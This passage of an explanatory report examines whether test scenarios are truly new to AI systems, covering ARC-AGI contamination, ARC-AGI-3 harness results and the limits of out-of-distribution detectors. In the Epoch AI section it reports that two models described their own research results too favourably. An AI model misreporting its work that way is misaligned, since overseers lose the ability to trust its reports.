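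A model that picked two different colours at random from the ten would get both right once in 90 attempts, and it would have no reason to mention colours at all. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that ARC data was well represented in Gemini 3's training. That seems right, but the colour code appears in public code and articles about the benchmark, so using it correctly does not show that the model had trained on any hidden task.

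The foundation worried instead that if the public and hidden tasks were similar enough, a model trained on a great many public or imitation tasks could do well on the hidden ones with little adaptation. It believed this was happening with both versions of the benchmark, but could not tell whether it was accidental or intentional. Chollet and colleagues also admit that "we cannot precisely quantify the magnitude of this effect".

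Properly measuring how much the ARC material affected Gemini 3's score would require training the model again without it, which only Google could do. A tester could replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols and see how far the score falls. That would show how much the score depended on the format, but not how much it depended on training on similar rules.

Scores on the private set have since risen sharply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25% in the results published on 4 December 2026, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that three other teams also passed 85%. Because the tasks were hidden and the systems ran offline, these scores are strong evidence that the systems can solve new puzzles of a known type.

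### Random generation from a template

Writing private tasks by hand is slow, so many designers have a program generate them. Suppose that a template reads "A bus carries a passengers, b get off and c get on", with each number drawn from 1 to 100. It has a million variants. If the training data contains a million random draws from the same template, the chance that a given variant is absent is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

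Six numbers would give a trillion variants, and a given variant would be absent with a probability of 99.9999%. A designer can therefore make exact duplicates as unlikely as necessary, as long as the generator is truly random and nobody reuses its output.

But every variant of the bus problem has the same solution, so the variants are semantic duplicates. A model that answers a new variant correctly may have learned the procedure from the others, as Olmo 3 probably did with the MuSR murder mysteries.

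A more advanced generator can produce new rules as well as new numbers, but developers can use the same technique for training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could ask a model to invent more ARC-style tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this would cover the space of possible tasks so densely that a hidden task would nearly always closely resemble one in the training data.

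### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another way to rule out memorized answers is to change a rule so that the usual answer becomes wrong. For example, 27 + 65 is 92 in ordinary arithmetic but 103 in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8. When asked for the base-nine sum, a model that repeats the answer it has encountered most often will give 92, while one that applies the new rule correctly will give 103.

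Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks by changing a rule in a standard task, including addition in unusual bases and chess with the knights and bishops starting on each other's squares. GPT-4 and other models of the time did substantially worse on these than on the standard versions, though usually better than chance. The researchers also checked whether the models had interpreted the altered rule correctly, because a model that misinterprets it will fail for reasons that have little to do with novelty.

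The altered rule may already be in the training data. Programmers write in base eight and base sixteen, and chess players have invented hundreds of variants. Part of a fall in the score may also be due to the altered task being harder, though this is less likely if people who know the ordinary rules do equally well on both tasks after practising the altered one.

### SAIL-ON

In the designs so far, the system's developers can often guess what the test will involve. In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme that tried to prevent this, called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Some research teams built test environments and invented changes to them, while others built agents without knowing what the changes would be. The environments included CartPole, Monopoly, a version of Angry Birds and a world based on Minecraft.

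A typical trial went as follows.

1. The agent's developers received the ordinary version of the environment and prepared their agent on it.
2. The agent played a series of episodes, of which the first ones were ordinary.
3. At a point that the agent did not know, the evaluators introduced a change, such as a new kind of object or different physics, and kept it for the rest of the trial.
4. The agent reported whether it had detected a change, while continuing to play.
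5. In a separate set of trials, the evaluators told the agent when the change had occurred, so that they could measure its response separately from its ability to detect the change.

A trial counted as a correct detection if the agent raised an alarm after the change and none before it. The evaluators also recorded the share of trials with false alarms and the number of changed episodes that passed before a correct detection. They measured the response by dividing the agent's performance after the change by a baseline agent's performance before it.

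Suppose an agent goes through ten trials. It raises a false alarm in one and misses the change in two. In the other seven, it raises its first alarm in the fourth changed episode. It then has 70% correct detections, 10% false alarms and an average delay of three episodes. If the baseline agent scored 200 points before the change and the new agent scores 150 after it, the performance ratio is 0.75.

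This protocol gives good evidence that a specific change was new to the agent. Most of the agents learned within the test environment or used models that their developers had written, so there was little risk of hidden exposure. But the developers knew the general categories of change that the programme used, such as new objects, actions and goals, so they could write software for a category without knowing the particular change.

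Separating the evaluators from the developers would protect less against prior exposure if the system were a language model. The evaluators could hide a new Monopoly rule from the developers, but the model might already have learned a similar one from the decades of house rules on the web.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark, also uses hidden, interactive environments. It was released in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games that people designed by hand. The agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, but no instructions, so it has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

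To make the games new, the designers avoided numbers, letters, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For instance, if two games each need a solution of 200 lines but a single program of 190 lines solves both, they are probably too similar. This is a practical version of the dissimilarity function and threshold that Boult and colleagues require, though nobody could run it against every existing video game.

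Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are split into a semi-private set and a fully private set of 55 each, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics from the public games. An entrant in the foundation's competition reported that results on the public games did not reliably predict the score on the hidden ones (ARC Prize, 2026).

The score depends on how efficiently the agent plays. If a person needs h actions to complete a level on first contact and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

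(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. The human figure h comes from a good but not exceptional performer among ten members of the public. An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A total of 8% therefore doesn't mean that the agent completed 8% of the levels.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored about half a per cent. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the semi-private set rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on 3 September, and Faisal gives the figures for December.

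| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness is the software that passes each game frame to the model and returns the model's action to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations.

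OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and eventually lost the record of its earliest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Both settings were already available to any customer. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings as fair, as long as testers clearly report them and the cost.

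The model's low score in July only partly reflected an inability to cope with new games. Much of the difficulty came from having to work out the game again at every turn. A failure in a new scenario is evidence about novelty only if the system can do a comparable familiar task under the same conditions.

A harness can also raise the score by supplying knowledge of the games. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

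Zeng and colleagues' own harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. It reached about 99% on the public games, but those games were online while the team was working, and the test's rules allowed a second model to retry any game that scored below 80. The score is therefore weaker evidence about new games than a verified result on the hidden set.

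### How new the hidden games were

GPT-6 Astra's scores leave little doubt that it can learn the hidden games. With the adapter, it scored almost 100%, and ARC Prize reports that it used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. It often turned a game into a short list of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

It is less certain that the games were new to Astra. By September the public games had been available for months, and OpenAI could have trained Astra on them or on imitations. The foundation tries to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark, but it can't inspect the training data of a closed model. The semi-private games had also passed through several AI companies' servers in earlier tests, and the foundation considers this a small risk. A defensible claim is that the hidden games were probably not in Astra's training data, but games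 of the same general type may have been.

The competition provides better protection against leaks because its systems run without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored a similar 75.56% on the public leaderboard, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its agents test guesses about a game with a few actions at a time, then record confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. The system does not train its weights on the test games, so it can learn their particular rules only by playing them. But its workflow reflects a person's knowledge of the benchmark, and at least one submission used weights that Frieder had trained further with reinforcement learning.

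The foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system for particular games and then testing it on them. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing it for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, using imitations of those games or hand-written strategies. Hiding the test games prevents task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting.

### Mistaking new games for old ones

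Earlier models' failures are some evidence that the games were unfamiliar. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the hidden games. AI coding agents compared the records with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

The models repeatedly interpreted the new games as familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Breakout. GPT-5.5 treated one public game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its actions testing rules that the game did not have. In the terms of Boult and colleagues, the game was new in the observation, but the model assigned it to an existing category, so it never became new to the agent.

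The model mistook a game for Breakout, which suggests that it had not memorized the game it was playing. The mistake also shows how training data can hurt performance in a new scenario, since a model without knowledge of Breakout could not have made it. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking, so it may have mentioned known games more often than it would have in a scored run.

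Some successes were accidental. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough for the error not to matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model kept its false theory and never recovered. A tester who saw only the first level would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned the game.

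### Small models with fully known training data

A researcher who trains a model from scratch can choose what it learns from. Suresh and colleagues, for example, trained a model on stories without typos. Work on ARC-AGI has produced more extreme cases. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts from random weights for each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone, and produces one answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI.

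Every puzzle is new to such a model in nearly the strongest possible sense. Its only prior knowledge is in the network's design, which its developers chose with ARC puzzles in mind.

Somewhat larger models do better, though they train on more puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer on the public training puzzles and the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not on the answers to those evaluation puzzles. Anyone can list everything that shaped its weights. But Vakde says every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so the model needed to recombine known concepts rather than discover new ones.

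These are the cleanest demonstrations of generalization because the researchers know everything in the training data, but they concern small models on narrow tasks. They can show that a kind of generalization is possible, but not that a large commercial model used it in a particular case.

### Models trained on historical text

The same idea works for language models if their training data is restricted by date. In December 2025, researchers at the universities of Zurich and Cologne described Ranke-4B, a family of language models that they were training from scratch on text of known date. Each version has 4 billion parameters and a different cut-off year, ranging from 1913 to 1946. Both world wars and nearly everything after them are new to the 1913 version.

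Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date gives a much stronger guarantee than telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1913. The guarantee fails if misdated later text gets into the training data. A scanned book may have a modern introduction, or a catalogue may list an annotated reprint under the date of the first edition. Fine-tuning can also introduce modern knowledge if people or current models write the example conversations. Testers can look for leaks by asking about later events, but a model that knows nothing about the Second World War may still have learned some later physics.

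Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by seeing whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, October 2026).

The date is well chosen because many of the parts already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1911, Einstein had calculated that the sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory gives about twice that. A model that merely repeated the 1911 literature would give the smaller figure, so testers could clearly distinguish repetition from the new theory.

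The testers know the answer, though, and could reveal part of it. A prompt that asks for a theory in which matter curves spacetime reveals the main idea. If the model writes a thousand theories and a physicist picks the right one, the physicist has supplied some of the knowledge. It would be better for the model to choose among its theories itself, by calculating the orbit each predicts for Mercury and comparing it with data from before 1911.

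If a model trained only on text from before 1911 failed, the result would be harder to interpret than a success. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on. Ranke-4B's training set has 80 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of the 4.6 trillion used to train the largest of the earlier OLMo models. A model could fail because it had learned too little physics and mathematics, even if the same architecture would succeed with more data.

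### How novelty expires

Historical models keep their cut-off permanently, but most scenarios stop being new as developers release new models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, faced this problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not encountered the method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models described their results too favourably.

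Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. They had to remember it and make it work rather than invent it, and they still did not fully succeed. Their higher scores therefore can't show that they were better at invention. To test that, Epoch AI would need another recent method that none of the four models knew.

Publication makes a test scenario lose its novelty sooner. This affects unsolved mathematical problems once someone posts a solution, and invented scenarios such as Anthropic's blackmail evaluation, which news coverage has made widely known. Keeping a test private delays the loss, but each round of testing on a company's servers is another chance for it to leak.

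A tester can allow for this by keeping several sets of hidden scenarios and using a fresh one for each generation of models. The ARC Prize Foundation is going further by replacing the format. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

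## What out-of-distribution detectors and their benchmarks show

Hidden tests only help with scenarios that somebody planned, so engineers often add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to catch unplanned ones in deployment. The detector scores each input for unfamiliarity and flags those beyond a threshold. The system may then refer a flagged input to a person, enter a safe state or decline to answer. A detector can be useful as an alarm and still provide poor evidence that an input was new, though people sometimes cite its flags as evidence of this afterwards.

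### From an input to an alarm

Most detectors use the internal results of a trained classifier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, write the decision rule as

flag x if S(x) ≥ λ,

where S(x) is the unfamiliarity score of the input x and λ is the threshold. Developers often set λ with familiar inputs that they held back from training, for example so that 5% of them cause an alarm. The methods differ mainly in how they compute S.

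A classifier computes a number for each class k, called a logit, f_k(x), and converts the logits into probabilities. The simplest detector looks at the highest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = max_k exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_c exp(f_c(x)).

A low MSP triggers an alarm. The energy score uses the overall size of the logits instead:

E(x) = T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T),

where T is a constant, often 1. Again, a low value triggers an alarm. Suppose that one image has logits of 5, 1 and 0, and another has 1, −3 and −4. The MSP is 0.976 for both, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score is 5.02 for the first image and 1.02 for the second, so an energy detector could flag the second image while an MSP detector treated both alike.

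Other detectors use the features e(x), the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis method describes the training features of each class c by their mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation by the usual spread. For uncorrelated features, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score when a feature's variance is 1, but only 1 when the variance is 9.

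The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to individual training items:

D_k(x) = ‖e(x) − e(x_(k))‖,

where x_(k) is the k-th closest training item. With k above 1, a single stray item can't make an input look familiar. This is ordinary nearest-neighbour distance, except that the trained network supplies the representation.

For the last family of detectors, developers train a generative model to estimate p(x), the probability of the input itself, and flag the input if log p(x) is below a cut-off. This method doesn't need a classifier.

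Researchers usually report the AUROC for separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They also report FPR@95, which is defined in two ways. In OpenOOD v1.5, it is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it flags 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In many other papers, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

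### Uncertainty and distance are not novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores based on a classifier do not show whether an input came from a different distribution. They say the MSP shows whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to assign, and the Mahalanobis distance shows whether the input has unusual features. They see no easy fix, because training does not require a classifier to learn what distinguishes its classes from everything else.

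Their clearest example is a small network they trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95% of test images from these classes. They then gave it photographs of dogs. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

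A classifier with only three classes is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. To find out how well any detector could do with each network's features, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using labelled examples of both. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar images it will be given.

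Even the oracle made errors on ImageNet-OOD, one of the test sets, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as 31,807 images from 637 classes that people selected to contain new classes and no other kind of shift. The oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the features of the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet images. Li and colleagues call the remainder irreducible error, which is a little strong because the oracle was linear and a more flexible classifier might have found differences that it missed.

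The second part of the experiment seems more damaging for detectors. Li and colleagues repeated the Mahalanobis test using only the directions in feature space that best separated the familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and wildlife photographs. The features often contained the information needed to detect unfamiliar images, but a developer would have to know what kind of novelty to expect to use it.

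Scores based on the logits have a different weakness, which is that even a good classifier should be unsure about some familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so more than one label could fit. When Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The scores also missed unfamiliar images, because a classifier can be very confident about an object it has no label for. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

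They found the same problem in text. BART, an early language model, had been trained on the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the same kind of threshold, the detector accepted as familiar over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, and over 92% of those from a third, QNLI. A detector that flagged inputs at random would have accepted 95%. Accepting SNLI examples is a less serious failure, because SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI and the model might have classified the examples correctly. QNLI is a better test because it has a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

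### Attempts to repair the scores

One possible fix is to show the classifier some unfamiliar inputs during training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans into "other" because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

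Outlier exposure is a related method that trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes. But on familiar classes in altered conditions, such as noisy images, it lowered accuracy by over 10%. Adding this kind of detector may therefore make a system worse at generalizing.

Another approach is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. This works to some extent because networks trained on little data tend to disagree about unusual inputs. With more training data they agree more, even about inputs that fit none of their labels. In an experiment with a related method, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the amount of familiar data grew.

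### Why likelihood fails

Generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles give higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to their own training images, even though such models seem better suited to the problem because they estimate how probable the input itself is. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied a similar case, where a model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood. They found that such models learn correlations between neighbouring pixels. A picture with a plain background, such as a handwritten digit, is easy to predict pixel by pixel, whatever it shows.

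Some researchers suggested that the models were right, and that house numbers lie in a region of high probability density that is too small for samples to land in. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the models must be wrong. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles, even with unlimited samples, so its true probability should be zero. On this view, a perfect model would be a perfect detector whenever the two distributions don't overlap.

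When familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, a more accurate model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. In a one-variable example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far below 0 scores higher values as more unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.92.

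The reason is that detection depends on a ratio of two probabilities:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar).

A generative model estimates only the denominator. The numerator depends on what kinds of unfamiliar input turn up, which can't be estimated from the training data. In experiments with image features, Li and colleagues also found that detection improved steadily as they made their model of the familiar data less accurate.

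### What no detector can learn

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also proved that any single score fails to detect some changes in distribution, the limit described earlier for tests on one input. For example, a model of a fair die assigns every roll a likelihood of one sixth. If a loaded die that always shows a six replaces the fair one, the model still assigns every roll one sixth, so a detector that uses the likelihood of single rolls can't detect the change. A different score could detect this die but would miss others.

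Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether a detector could learn to avoid such errors from enough familiar data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest possible error, as the amount of data grows, for every allowed pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. No such algorithm exists if any pair is allowed. Under conditions that ordinary neural networks usually meet, none exists even if the two distributions can't overlap. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to the performance measures that researchers commonly report and again found cases in which detection isn't learnable.

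Detection is learnable, however, if familiar and new inputs do not overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is technically finite, but a colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 256 to the power of 3,072 possible versions, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance.

Assuming a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is more useful. Suppose that every unfamiliar input is more than τ away from every possible familiar one. A detector that accepts inputs within τ of a training item and flags the rest will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will wrongly flag fewer familiar ones as the training data grows. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* proves that detection is learnable in this case, though without further assumptions nobody can say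 in advance how much data will be enough. It also finds positive results under some other natural assumptions, and suggests that practical detectors may work because real data has properties like these.

This is hard to apply to a novelty claim because someone has to know τ. A developer who knows that all unfamiliar inputs lie at least τ away from the familiar ones already knows a lot about what the system will encounter. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should not expect a universal detector and that different applications need different detectors.

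### Detectors as practical alarms

An alarm can be useful even without the guarantees that these theorems concern. If a medical classifier is unsure about a scan, a doctor should probably look at it, whether the scan is new or merely ambiguous. For this use, it doesn't matter that the MSP measures uncertainty rather than novelty. The MSP also takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already produces the probabilities.

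Detectors also do well when the unfamiliar inputs are very different from the familiar ones. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues report in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a Vision Transformer, a common type of image network, separated CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from images of house numbers with an AUROC of over 0.995. Its AUROC was still about 0.96 in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

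This defence supports using detectors only as alarms for the kinds of input on which developers have tested them. A car's detector is useful if it reliably flags a camera covered in mud, but that reliability doesn't show that an unflagged street scene resembles the training data, or that a flagged one differs from it.

### How researchers build the benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5 is a widely used attempt to make tests of detectors comparable. For its CIFAR-10 benchmark, a classifier trains on 50,000 photographs from ten classes. The familiar test set contains 9,000 more photographs from the same classes. The unfamiliar images come from other public collections. The "near" group contains photographs of other objects, and the "far" group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues left out about 2,500 images whose content overlapped with the familiar classes, and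 they kept a separate set of unfamiliar images for tuning the detectors. In many earlier studies, researchers had tuned detectors on the test images themselves.

Even careful benchmark designers sometimes let detectors train on classes that are supposed to be unfamiliar. In the first version of OpenOOD, the unfamiliar images available for training shared classes with the unfamiliar test images. Detectors that used those training images were therefore recognizing classes they had trained on instead of detecting unknown ones.

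The "near" and "far" labels mean different things on different benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, they reflect what the images show. ImageNet-1K has too many classes for that approach, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Because "far" on that benchmark means easy to detect, it would be circular to conclude from the results that detectors do better on images further from the training data.

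Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and found that none was best on every dataset. This fits the theory that every detection score works badly for some kinds of novelty. So a developer can't choose a detector by its average benchmark result without knowing which test sets resemble the intended use.

### New classes and new conditions

Some unfamiliar images, such as blurry photographs of dogs, still show a familiar class. The standard OpenOOD tests leave such images out, while the "full-spectrum" tests include them and count them as familiar. A good detector should accept these images and flag animals that the classifier has no label for. All current methods performed much worse on the full-spectrum tests.

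Other researchers label the same images differently. Mukhoti and colleagues count two types of image as out-of-distribution: "shifted" images, which look different but show familiar things, and "near" images, which look similar but show something else. They generated test images of both types by computer, and leading detectors did consistently worse on them than on the usual benchmarks. Whether a detector should flag a pencil drawing of a dog therefore depends on which paper's definition is used.

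This matters when someone cites a detector's result to support a novelty claim. If the claim is that a car drove safely in fog for the first time, a detector built for new classes may correctly flag nothing, because the scene contains only familiar cars and pedestrians. That result doesn't show whether the training data contained fog.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar test sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked whether the images that ImageNet benchmarks treat as unfamiliar really were. They searched 400 random images from each of the common test sets for objects from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

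| "Unfamiliar" test set | Images that contain a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlapped. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". In other cases, the picture also contained a familiar object, such as a plate beside a table knife.

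A perfect detector would classify these images as familiar, and the benchmark would count each one as an error, giving the detector an apparent error rate of about 57% on Species. These images also hurt the scores of better models more than those of weaker ones. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognized the oranges in the background, which the benchmark recorded as a mistake. A weaker network mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark credited it with detecting something unfamiliar. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, some error rates fell by more than half.

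Some of the evidence against detectors may be unsound. Li and colleagues report that scores based on logits did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that images in this class often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. If the zebra images were still in the test, the classifier was sometimes right to be confident. The experiments with dogs and with ImageNet-OOD don't have this problem.

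Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves because they concluded that no automatic filter would work. A filter good enough to find the familiar objects would already be the detector that the test was meant to measure. On NINCO, many newer methods failed to beat the simple MSP consistently. Many, including some that did well on natural photographs, also failed on artificial images like those a broken camera might produce.

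OpenOOD v1.5's ImageNet-1K benchmark includes NINCO, but it also uses Textures and 980 categories from SSB-hard. Its near-OOD group has about eight times as many images from SSB-hard as from NINCO.

### Pretrained models and "unknown" classes

The usual benchmark design assumes that the classifier trained only on the familiar images. OpenOOD v1.5 makes an exception for CLIP and DINOv2, which were pretrained on large amounts of other data. CLIP trained on web images and captions, which almost certainly included many of the supposedly unknown animals, foods and textures.

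A high score from such a model can still be useful, since it may show that the model can tell a flying fox from the 1,000 classes on a developer's list. But that ability may well depend on having seen many flying foxes in training, and it differs from recognizing something the model has never encountered. As *OODBench* pointed out, nobody can verify that a category was missing from the training data of a model trained on the open web. For these models, "unknown" means only that the class is not on the current list of labels.

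### A driving score that recognized the dataset

Companies that test self-driving cars record much more video than people can watch, so a program that picks out unusual clips would save them a lot of work. Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a natural way to do this. They used V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, to turn short pieces of video into embeddings. They then hid half of each piece and trained a small network to predict the embedding of the full version from that of the masked version. The novelty score of a clip was the average prediction error:

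score = 1 − cos(predicted embedding, actual embedding).

The small network trained only on clips from nuScenes, a collection of driving videos from Boston and Singapore. The first test used 32 routine nuScenes clips and 32 clips worth reviewing. Of the clips worth reviewing, 10 came from nuScenes and 22 from two other collections, Waymo and BDD100K.

The researchers measured success by average precision. To compute it, they ranked the clips by score, calculated at each correct clip the share of clips up to that point that were correct, and averaged these shares. If the three correct clips in a set rank first, third and sixth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. The novelty score reached 0.89. A random ranking would get about 0.50, the share of correct clips in the researchers' set.

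For a fairer test, the researchers used 83 nuScenes clips, of which 20 were worth reviewing. Chance performance was now 0.24, and the same network reached only 0.29. An untrained version of the network and a simple nearest-neighbour score both reached 0.30. Training on about five times as much video made no real difference.

The score reflected which dataset a clip came from. It separated Waymo and BDD100K clips from nuScenes clips with an AUROC of 0.965, and it averaged 0.103 for the outside clips and 0.027 for nuScenes. The datasets differ in cameras, resolution and colour, so the score could separate them without responding to anything that happened on the road. Membership tests had the same problem when one group of texts was older than the other.

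The embeddings did contain some of the relevant information, because a simple classifier trained on 437 labelled nuScenes clips reached an average precision of 0.50 on the fair test. Only 20 clips were worth reviewing, so all of these figures are uncertain, and they cover one video model and one scoring method.

The score was very good at detecting footage from another car in another city, which was new to a network trained on nuScenes. But people who call a driving scenario new usually mean an unusual event, not an unfamiliar camera. Pavuluri and colleagues recommend drawing both routine and unusual clips from every source, so that recognizing the source doesn't help tell them apart.

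### When new inputs are rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones, whereas in deployment new inputs may be very rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is new, and that a detector flags 95% of new inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are new and 99,900 are familiar. The detector flags 95 of the new inputs and 4,995 of the familiar ones, so the share of its alarms that are correct is

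95 / (95 + 4,995) = 0.019.

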